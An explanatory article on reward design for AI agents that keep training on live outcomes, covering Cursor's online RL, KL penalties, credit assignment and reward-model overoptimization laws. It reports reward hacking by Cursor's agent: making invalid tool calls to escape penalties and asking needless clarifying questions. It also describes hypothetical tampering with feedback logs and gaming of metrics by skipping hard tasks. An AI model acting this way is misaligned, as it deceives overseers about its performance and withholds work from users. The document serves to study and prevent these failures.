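# Reward channels for AI agents that keep learning from real-world outcomes

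## What a reward channel is, and how an endless training loop differs from a finite run

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Developers of language models have mostly used it before release. They train the model for a while, stop, test the result and ship it. Some systems now keep training after release, using scores that come from real-world events, such as a programmer keeping a suggested edit or a customer coming back with a complaint. The reward channel is everything between such an event and the number that reaches the training algorithm, including sensors, logs, filters, scoring rules and often a second model that predicts scores.

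A coding assistant is a good running example because at least one company, the code-editor maker Cursor, already trains its assistants this way. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The situation is the state of the programmer's code, plus any request that came with it. The action is the assistant's output, which can be an edit, a question, or nothing. The reward is a number that the developers' software assigns to that action afterwards.

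Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A policy that maximizes this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold follows from the three reward values, without anyone programming it into the model. Changing the penalty from −0.25 to −0.5 would raise it to 40%.

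The update is the step that changes the model's weights. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives its core as Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient term is the direction to move the weights θ to make action a more likely in situation s. Ψ is a number for how good the action turned out to be. The action becomes more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula has no term for the programmer, so if a logging error turns a rejection into an acceptance, the weights move exactly as they would for a real acceptance.

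The formula also requires that the actions come from the policy being updated. After one update the model has changed, and the old records come from the previous version. As Jain explains, collecting new records requires putting the new version in front of users, so a developer who wants to learn from live outcomes in this way has to keep releasing new versions.

### From a kept edit to a changed weight

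RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) documents the whole path from a user's action to new weights in an open reproduction of Cursor's method. When a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the editor plugin reports "accepted". If the programmer does something else, or ten seconds pass without a Tab, the plugin reports "not accepted". A receiving program collects the request, the model's response and the plugin's report. A second program turns the report into a reward. A third computes the update and sends new weights back to the service, which then answers the next programmer. A production pipeline usually also has a filter before the scoring to discard records that look malformed.

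Somebody made a decision at each of these steps. Under the ten-second limit, for example, a suggestion that a programmer reads for eleven seconds and likes counts as a rejection, while one that a programmer accepts with Tab and deletes a minute later counts as a success. Rewarding edits that the user keeps, instead of edits that the user accepts, fixes the second error, but somebody must then decide whether to check after an hour, after a day, or at the next release of the software. RLinf had too few live users to try its channel at scale, so it used grades from another language model instead. The average test score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which is evidence that the system works but not that programmers would be happier.

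### The true reward, the proxy, and three ways to go wrong

The true reward is how good an outcome is by the standard the developers care about. For a coding assistant, that might be whether an edit does its job and leaves the code easy to work on. Developers seldom measure this directly. Training instead maximizes a proxy reward, a measured or predicted number that stands in for the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the true reward minus the proxy the "proxy gap". A constant gap would be harmless because it wouldn't change how outputs rank. The survey defines a reward as misspecified when the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true reward. For example, if the proxy is whether an edit survives, a careful fix that the programmer then reworks can score below a shallow patch that survives only because nobody opens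 the file again.

Outcomes often come late or not at all. In those cases, developers train a reward model to predict how good an output is. A reward model for the coding assistant could be trained on past edits and whether users kept them, and it could then score a new edit immediately. The more familiar kind of reward model learns from people who compare two outputs and pick the better one. Both kinds add a step to the reward channel and introduce errors of their own.

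Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy through behavior the designers did not want. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a case from Cursor's coding agent. Their pipeline discarded records containing an invalid tool call (a request to read a file, run a command and so on). The model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded record could not produce a negative reward. The fault was in the filter, not the scoring rule, which is a good reason to consider the reward channel as a whole.

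Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, because the signal no longer tracks the goal. Lambert separates it from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. Cursor's agent also came close to overoptimization. It received no penalty for code it did not write, so it could avoid a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. Programmers want some of these questions, because some requests are ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues found that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing an edit would have kept falling if they had not changed the reward.

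Reward tampering is interference with the channel itself, whether with the measurement, the people who give feedback, or the reward model. For instance, a coding assistant that can run commands might change the plugin's settings so that every rejection is reported as an acceptance. In their taxonomy, Wang and colleagues put attacks on logs, tests and tools at a separate level from the more common exploitation of surface features such as length or a deferential tone. Researchers use the terms loosely, and the same survey lists overoptimization and tampering among the near-synonyms of reward hacking. The distinction still matters in practice, because a better scoring rule can fix the clarifying questions but can't stop a model that can write its own scores.

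### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of change in a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and an earlier version, called the reference policy. It is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible outcomes, where P is an outcome's probability under the current policy and Q is its probability under the reference. The result is in units called nats.

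Suppose the assistant has only two possible actions, editing and asking a question. The reference policy edits 90% of the time and asks 10% of the time. After some training the split is 50–50. The KL divergence is then

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 ≈ 0.51 nats.

A smaller shift, to asking 20% of the time, gives only about 0.04 nats, so the KL divergence grows much faster than the change in percentage points. Swapping the two policies in the 50–50 case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. Because of this asymmetry, the KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners commonly call it one, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. Research on overoptimization often uses its square root, written d, which is about 0.71 for the 50–50 policy.

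A KL penalty subtracts the divergence, times a constant β, from the reward. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the shift to 50–50 is about 0.05, so training will favor the shift only if it raises the reward by more than that. A real language model has too many possible outputs to list, so the training software samples text from the current model and compares the probabilities that the current model and a frozen copy of the reference model assign to it. The penalty depends only on how much the model changes, so asking more questions because requests are vague and asking more to avoid blame receive the same penalty if the probabilities move by the same amount.

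### Finite runs and endless loops

In a finite run, the developers assemble prompts or simulated tasks, choose a reward, and freeze a copy of the starting model as the reference policy. They then train the model, saving checkpoints, and pick one to test and release. In an endless loop, they release a model, collect outcomes from its use, retrain on them and release the result, then repeat the cycle with no planned end. Cursor's cycle takes about five hours. Because training continues, the developers never have a complete training curve from which to choose the best point.

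If a checkpoint goes bad during a finite run, engineers see some bad samples and delete it. In an online loop, the intermediate versions are the product, and programmers have to work with them because their reactions are the training data. Developers can limit this exposure. RLinf suggests starting with users who opt in, and Cursor runs automated tests on every candidate before release, though these catch only the failures that someone thought to test for.

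A developer can also rerun a simulated task. A popular training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same prompt several times and scores each attempt against the others. This works when each attempt can start from an identical copy of a code repository, but a live programmer sees one suggestion and reacts once. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents during deployment, rules out GRPO for this reason, as does RLinf. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) adds that in recommender systems, showing a person one item changes that person's state, so even an immediate second try would not be the same situation.

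When each situation has only one action and one outcome, a good action is hard to tell from a lucky one. Jackson and colleagues describe their training signal as noisy and say that progress takes large batches. Reusing old records helps if they aren't too old. When Fallah and colleagues let each record stay in use for more updates, performance improved up to a limit of 25 updates. At 50, training became unstable because many records came from a policy too different from the current one.

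An endless loop also has a moving target, whereas the tasks and scoring rule stay fixed in the simplest finite run. Programmers using a deployed assistant change languages and libraries, and they also adjust to the assistant. Once they trust it, they may read its edits less carefully before accepting them, and the same acceptance rate is then weaker evidence of quality. Fallah and colleagues built a harsh version of a moving target, in which a second model attacked the agent through conversation and adapted as the agent improved. Before any training, the attacker cut the rate at which the agent followed its rules from 54.3% to 27.2%.

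After a finite run ends, evaluators can spend weeks testing the same weights that customers will receive. In an endless loop, each update makes the last evaluation slightly out of date. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on agents that learn without changing their weights, lists the need for a new evaluation and safety cycle for every update among the main drawbacks of the weight-based approach. Five hours between updates is enough time for automated test suites but not for a long investigation by outsiders.

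The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A company that trains a new model every few months, partly on users' ratings of the last one, is also running a loop, but a slow one with time for a full test in each round.

### How far an update can go, and what it changes

An endless training loop can still limit how far an agent changes. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts written with Rauno Arike and others, Subramani calls updates "unbounded" if they let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that was extensively tested before release. Bounded updates keep the agent within some range of that checkpoint, whereas a bounded run is limited in time. A loop can go on for years with bounded updates if something holds every version close to the tested one, and a short run under a badly chosen reward can end far from where it began.

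The sequence also covers whether people can read what the agent has learned. It treats both properties as matters of degree and describes the risks as much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable. Nobody can then look up what changed or simply remove it. The sequence expresses hope that companies will keep such agents from the general public, but acknowledges that some of the hardest work, such as research in mathematics or on cancer, may require them.

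How easily people can read what an agent has learned depends largely on where the learning is stored. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents as using experience and feedback to update the model's parameters, the persistent state of its "harness", or both. The harness is the software around the model, and its state can include notes the agent writes for itself to read later. Suppose a faulty log records a bad edit as a success. An agent with a text memory may write down that this kind of edit works, and a developer who finds the line can delete it. If the same error enters a weight update, its effect is spread across many parameters and mixed with the effects of everything else in that batch.

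Some evidence so far suggests that weight updates, though less readable than a written memory, work better. In the attack experiment by Fallah and colleagues, the best weight-based method reached a 75.2% success rate. An agent given only earlier examples in its prompt reached 24.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 27.2%. The test covered 100 scenarios and one 8-billion-parameter model, and a well-organized memory might do better than a collection of examples. Weight updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* cites some evidence that the problem is worse in larger language models.

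### Why developers want to learn from deployment

Learning from live use is attractive despite these drawbacks for two reasons. First, it involves real users, who are hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues point out that a training environment can reproduce a coding agent's computer much more easily than the person directing it, and that models of users introduce their own errors. Second, *Learning on the Job* describes every interaction as a learning opportunity and holds that current agents miss almost all of them. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, which currently does little to improve the model even though deployment reveals its real mistakes.

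According to the essay, the labs are betting instead that an agent trained on enough simulated tasks, with a long enough context window (the text a model can take in at once), will learn a job within a single session, with no change to its weights. The essay argues that simulation works for tasks an agent can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. An agent can't repeatedly restart a real business, court case or election campaign, and the outcome may not be known for months or years.

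## Turning real-world outcomes into a reward signal

To train an agent on real outcomes, developers first have to choose which outcome to count and how long to wait for it. Then they need a way to credit it to particular actions, a rule for missing or invalid records, and weights if there is more than one signal. These choices can lead to reward hacking, even though most look like routine data engineering. At Cursor, both of the hacks described earlier arose from actions that the reward channel left unscored.

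### Which outcome to count

Cursor started with about the quickest outcome available, whether a programmer accepts a suggested edit. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and Jain puts the traffic at over 400 million requests a day. To show fewer useless suggestions, Cursor trained Tab itself on acceptances and rejections, so that the model that reads the code also learns when to suggest nothing. An alternative is a separate filter, such as one Jain describes that an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. That filter was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and it suppressed any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's production reward is more complicated than the 0.75 and −0.25 of the earlier example, because it also accounts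 for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with a fifth fewer interruptions. Both figures are needed to show this improvement, because the acceptance rate alone also rises when a model stops attempting anything difficult.

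Acceptance reveals little about what happens to the code afterwards. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two later measurements for Cursor's coding agent. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. Cursor uses both to compare versions of the software around the model, and similar measurements can serve as rewards. Both can miss failures, because bad code can survive if nobody reads it and a user who gives up may not reply.

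In advertising, the outcome that matters is usually a sale, but Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Meta's ad-writing model on clicks. They call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare and noisy to use. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people see an ad, 100 click on it and 5 buy something. Random variation is about 10 clicks or 2 purchases in either direction. A text that is 20% better would bring 20 more clicks and one more purchase, so only the increase in clicks would exceed the random variation.

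Forecasting has a cleaner outcome, because an event either happens or it doesn't. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that takes 500 questions a day from public websites, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The agent searches the web and gives a probability p. The reward is −(p − z)², where z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The agent always earns the highest average reward by reporting the real probability. If the real chance is 70%, an agent that answers 70% gets −0.21 on average, while an agent that answers 100% gets −0.30.

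Under this reward, the agent is still free to look up the odds on prediction markets, which Han and colleagues acknowledge can be a substantial advantage. Copying the odds produces a good forecast, so it counts as reward hacking only if the developers wanted an agent that can forecast on its own.

### How long to wait

Quick signals are plentiful, and they come from the model currently in use. If Cursor waited a week for each outcome while releasing a new checkpoint every five hours, the outcomes would come from a model more than 30 versions old. Records that old can make training unstable, as they did in the experiments by Fallah and colleagues.

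Quick signals are also noisy, but random errors matter less than they seem to. A programmer is about as likely to reject a good suggestion by accident under one policy as under another, so the effect averages out over enough records. Systematic errors don't average out. For example, the ten-second limit in RLinf's reproduction of Tab penalizes long suggestions regardless of quality, because they take longer to read. Training on more records would reinforce the model's bias toward short suggestions.

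Waiting for a later outcome captures things an early one can't, such as whether the code ran and whether the programmer had to rewrite it. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's agent currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper", because users would be judging a finished piece of work.

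Any deadline for collecting outcomes will miss some of them. FutureWorld asks its questions at 8 p.m. and looks up the answers at 8:30 the next evening. Over five days, it could not retrieve an answer for an average of 35.65% of the questions, because websites published late or events were postponed or canceled. Han and colleagues discard these questions but regret doing so, since some of the answers would have appeared a day or two later. The discarded questions are probably not a random sample, so subjects whose sources publish slowly will be underrepresented in training. For a separate benchmark not used for training, the team waits an extra day and gets more answers.

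A system can also wait for an event instead of a deadline. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for code completion at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When the programmer's editor requests a suggestion, the software records the code just before and just after the cursor. As long as both pieces stay intact and the cursor stays between them, the software treats the gap as unfinished. When the programmer changes either piece or moves to another file, the software takes whatever now fills the gap as the finished answer. A second language model trims this answer to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request. Echo then trains the completion model to write that code directly, which is supervised learning and involves no reward.

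Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which is good evidence that the acceptance rate did not rise just because the model made fewer suggestions. However, Dong and colleagues note that finished code can be a quick hack that the programmer settled for, in which case the model learns to produce the hack.

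Developers can update an agent on quick signals and use slow ones to check whether the quick ones still track what matters. They can also train a reward model on slow outcomes from the past, as Meta did with its record of ad clicks.

### Crediting one action among many

A session with a coding agent can involve hundreds of actions and end in a single outcome. The simplest approach is to give every action the same final reward, so that Ψ in the update formula from Lambert's textbook is constant throughout the session. If the agent makes 200 tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, and still finishes the job, training makes all 200 calls more likely, including the mistake. Over many sessions, the mistake will appear a little less often in successful sessions than in failed ones, but detecting such a small difference takes a lot of data.

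Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes this problem in attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Cursor inserted a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong, such as a list of available tools when the agent had called one that didn't exist. With the hint in its context, the model assigns a lower probability to the bad call and a higher one to a valid replacement. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the hint toward the ones it assigns with it, for that turn only. The model is still trained on the reward for the whole attempt as well.

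*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and scores each action separately. A judging model reads the action and whatever comes right after it, either the user's next message or the result of a tool call, and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. If a user asks the same question again, for example, the previous answer probably gets −1. When the message or result contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge also writes a hint, which the system uses in much the same way as Cursor does. The system doesn't train on background requests, such as those that organize the agent's memory.

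For longer tasks, Wang, Chen and colleagues add the judge's score for each step to the score for the final outcome. On competition mathematics problems with tools, the agent scored 0.25 with both and 0.19 with the outcome alone. On tasks in graphical interfaces, it scored 0.33 with both and 0.31 with the outcome alone, but the researchers tested it on the same tasks they had trained it on, so this gain is little evidence of improvement on new ones. Running the judge also takes extra computing power.

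The tests of learning from conversation used language models in place of people, playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The researchers counted sessions until the agent reliably met each simulated user's preferences from its first reply. When all three users shared one model, votes and hints together took 10.3 sessions on average, votes alone took 14.1, and hints alone took 29.7. Two systems that store notes in a memory without changing the model took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the advantage over memory disappeared: votes and hints together took 15.0 sessions, and both memory systems took 15.1. The preferences were also simple matters of style. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases.

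The simulated student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, so the judge rewarded the agent for writing it that way, although a real teacher using the same model might call that a failure. A judge that relies on the user's reaction rewards whatever that user likes, which can include flattery.

Comparison is another way to assign credit. Advertisers on Facebook often test several texts for one ad while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same, so any difference in clicks is due to either the text or noise. Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of such texts and trained a reward model to predict which one got the higher click rate. A reward model trained to predict the click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. In a ten-week randomized test in early 2024 with almost 35,000 advertisers, those using a text-writing model trained with the pairwise reward model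 had a 6.7% higher click rate than those using a model that had only learned to imitate good ads.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly takes the click rate of a generated ad and subtracts that of the human-written ad for the same product. For example, a generated ad for a popular phone might get clicks from 5% of viewers where the human-written ad got 6%, while one for a garden hose gets 2% where the human-written ad got 1.5%. The garden hose ad earns the higher reward because it did better than the human-written version, even though its raw click rate is lower than the phone ad's.

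Forecasts are the easiest case. A prediction about the temperature in Dallas doesn't change the temperature, so the agent can attempt the same question several times and training can compare the attempts. FutureWorld uses four attempts per question and trains with GRPO, which can't be used with a live programmer who reacts only once. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. Han and colleagues also describe two earlier efforts that trained on questions already resolved. One used about 110,000 questions and a 14-billion-parameter model, and the other used about 10,000 questions and a 120-billion-parameter model. Both improved the models' forecasts, but they supplied the background information in advance, so the models never learned what to search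 for.

### Missing and invalid records in Cursor's Composer

In March 2026, Cursor described how it had extended the approach behind Tab to Composer, its coding agent. Software in the editor turns users' behavior into signals, and data pipelines carry them to the training system. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards and computes new weights. Cursor then runs automated tests on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

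Moving quickly keeps the records recent. According to Jackson and colleagues, older records would make training harder and raise the risk of reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran A/B tests of the results on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the model was trained on. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Train on anonymized “successful user-correction” events*, a reply apparently from the company's staff lists acceptances, rejections, follow-up behavior and explicit feedback among the signals used in training. The tests are therefore good evidence that training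 improved the measures it targeted, but weaker evidence that the code got better in ways Cursor doesn't measure.

The first hack came from the rule for invalid tool calls. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the agent faces a task on which it has a 20% chance of success. Trying is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives −1. If the agent's chance of success is p, trying the task has an expected reward of 2p − 1. If the agent makes a broken tool call instead, the pipeline discards the record and the agent's reward is 0. A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward than trying on every task where the agent is more likely to fail than to succeed. With a 20% chance of success, the difference is 0.6.

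This setup discards the records of broken calls, so those calls are never directly rewarded or penalized. Valid attempts that fail do produce updates, and each update makes valid attempts at that kind of task less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the alternatives become more likely. These include broken calls, and no penalty reverses their increase.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an agent with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6 by trying and gets −1 by breaking the call. Trying then scores better on average for any task the agent has some chance of completing.

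Scoring every failed call as −1 would be a mistake, because some failures aren't the agent's fault. Suppose a tool succeeds 60% of the time, and successes score +1 and failures −1, so its average reward is 0.2. If the tool's supplier is offline 15% of the time and each outage is also scored −1, the average drops to 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.02, and the agent has almost no reason to use a good tool. Discarding the outages would keep the average at 0.2.

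Making this distinction requires knowing why a call failed. Heule and Katz describe the categories Cursor uses to monitor its tools: invalid arguments, an unexpected environment, a supplier's outage, a user who aborted the call, and a timeout. Supplier outages are the safest to discard. Timeouts are harder to handle because a search can time out when the codebase is huge or when the agent wrote an inefficient query. If the pipeline discarded all timeouts, an agent could avoid a penalty by writing a slow query, just as it could by making a broken call. Aborted calls are also risky to discard because users often stop an agent when it is doing something wrong.

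Dropping records is a problem when the agent can influence which ones are dropped. FutureWorld's rules guard against this. An agent that fails to give a valid probability gets −1, the lowest score any forecast can receive, so it can't gain by spoiling its answer. Questions without a retrievable outcome are dropped, but the agent can't affect whether, for example, a weather site publishes on time.

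### Clarifying questions and other ways of doing nothing

Composer's second hack was to avoid a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, which is a valid action. With the same scores and a 40% chance that the edit succeeds, editing has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Asking carries no penalty and scores 0, so the agent asks. After the user answers, the edit may still be risky, and asking another question still scores 0.

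The repair for broken calls would not work here, because an agent that scored −1 for every question would never ask one, even when a request was ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized, but they did not publish the new formula. One possible formula gives the question credit for the final result and subtracts a small penalty for the interruption, say 0.3. If asking raised the chance of success from 40% to 80% on an ambiguous request, but only from 40% to 45% on a clear one, the agent would gain from asking only when the request was ambiguous.

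| Request | Edit now | Ask, with questions scored 0 | Ask, scored by final result minus 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Clear | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

The agent asks about both requests when questions are scored 0, but under the new rule it asks about the ambiguous request and goes ahead with the clear one. The new rule also delays scoring, because the system can't score a question until the edit that follows it has succeeded or failed.

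How heavily to penalize an agent for interrupting depends partly on the user's taste. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about training at Cursor, Robinson (2026) says that some users want an agent to ask or push back more, while others want it to trust what they have confirmed. Cursor now directly tests its models' judgment about when to interrupt.

Silence causes a similar problem in code completion. Programmers often need no suggestion, so Echo's training data includes examples where the right output is nothing. Dong and colleagues found that too many of these examples made the model "lazy". Staying silent is so easy to learn that the model falls back on it. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture was one silent example for every ten with code, and larger datasets needed a smaller share of silent examples.

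An agent that avoids hard requests can appear to improve if its team tracks only the percentage of edits that users keep. Suppose an agent gets 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones. They keep 54 + 16 = 70 edits, or 70%. If the agent stops attempting the hard requests, the percentage rises to 90%, but users keep only 54 edits.

### Weighting several signals

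When a reward combines several signals, their weights determine how much of one the agent will trade for another. Suppose a kept edit adds 1 to the reward and each second of waiting subtracts 0.01. The agent will take 10 extra seconds whenever that raises the chance of a kept edit by more than 10 percentage points. Picking these weights sets that trade-off, even though few people would choose it explicitly.

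A rare signal has little effect on the total reward unless it is weighted heavily. Suppose a shortcut raises the share of kept edits by one percentage point and the share of users who complain from 0.5% to 0.7%. If a kept edit adds 1 to the reward and a complaint subtracts 1, the shortcut gains 0.01 and loses 0.002, so training will favor it. To reverse this, a complaint must weigh more than five times as much as a kept edit. Overlapping signals have the opposite problem, because they reward much the same thing twice. In a system that rewards both acceptance and survival, an edit that lasts has usually earned the acceptance reward already.

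OpenClaw-RL adds the final outcome to the average of the judge's votes on each step. If a successful outcome counts as 1, a unanimous vote of −1 on a step cancels it for that step. Training can therefore discourage a bad step in a successful session, but a mistaken judge has as much influence as the outcome.

A weighted penalty can also limit a side effect of the reward. Meta's ad-writing model tended to produce texts that were too long when trained on a click-based reward, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token, along with a KL penalty. The length penalty is based on the developers' judgment of the model's output, not on anything that advertisers or their customers did.

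## Estimating how far a fixed reward model can be optimized

A reward model learns from the outputs of an earlier policy. Training then pushes the current policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, which may be unlike anything the reward model was trained on. Developers want to know how far a policy can move before higher scores no longer indicate better outputs. OpenAI researchers made the first careful measurement of this in 2022. Their models are now very old, but later work still relies on their setup and formulas.

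### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring overoptimization requires the true reward of many outputs at every stage of training, and human judgments on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

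They used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. Instead, the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the average gold score rose and then fell.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer by proxy score was a description of a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, slightly better than the sponge's. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall only appears in averages over many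 prompts.

Two formulas fit the averages well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward R is

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling.

R starts at zero, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants α and β come from fitting the data. Roughly, α is how fast the policy improves at first and β is how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. (This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.)

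Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

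### Where the peak is

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve at distance d is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting this back into the formula gives a peak gain of βd*. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, or d = e × d*, which is about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are round numbers rather than values from the experiment. The gain peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where it is 0.4 × 4.5 ≈ 1.8. It falls to zero at d = exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2, or about 148 nats.

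The shape of the curve is the same for any α and β. At x times the peak distance, the policy has x(1 − log x) times the peak gain:

| Distance, as a multiple of d* | Gain, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |
| 4 | −155% |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so developers who stop somewhat early or late lose little. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in the experiment grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose a loop trains against one unchanging reward model and reaches the peak after ten days. If the formula holds, the policy is no better than the original after 27 days, and after 40 days it is worse than the original by one and a half times its peak gain. A finite run might end before this happens, but a loop that keeps moving away from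 its starting policy gets there eventually. The proxy reward keeps rising during the decline, so developers can't use it to detect the problem.

The peak is hard to predict because d* depends exponentially on α/β. With α still at 1, the peak is at 41 nats if β is 0.35 and at 11.5 nats if β is 0.45. Developers who misjudge β by an eighth can therefore be wrong about the safe KL divergence by a factor of about two.

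For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret the curves.

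In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the true reward plus random noise, so the top-scoring outputs are partly good and partly lucky. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, outputs that score 2 points above average are only 1 point better on average. The true reward then keeps rising under optimization, but half as fast as the proxy score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail for other distributions. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, a higher score can go with a lower true value among the top scorers.

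The extremal kind occurs when optimization moves the policy to outputs where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason the gold score fell, and that β mostly measures it.

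Causal Goodhart comes from treating a correlation as a cause. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer makes it longer without improving it. In the experiment this would look much like noise, so the curves can't separate the two.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the payment. The equivalent here is a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that the formulas may not hold for models that are. Their gold model also only read text, so the policy had no logs to edit or users to persuade, while a deployed agent may have both.

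### Reward-model size, data and policy size

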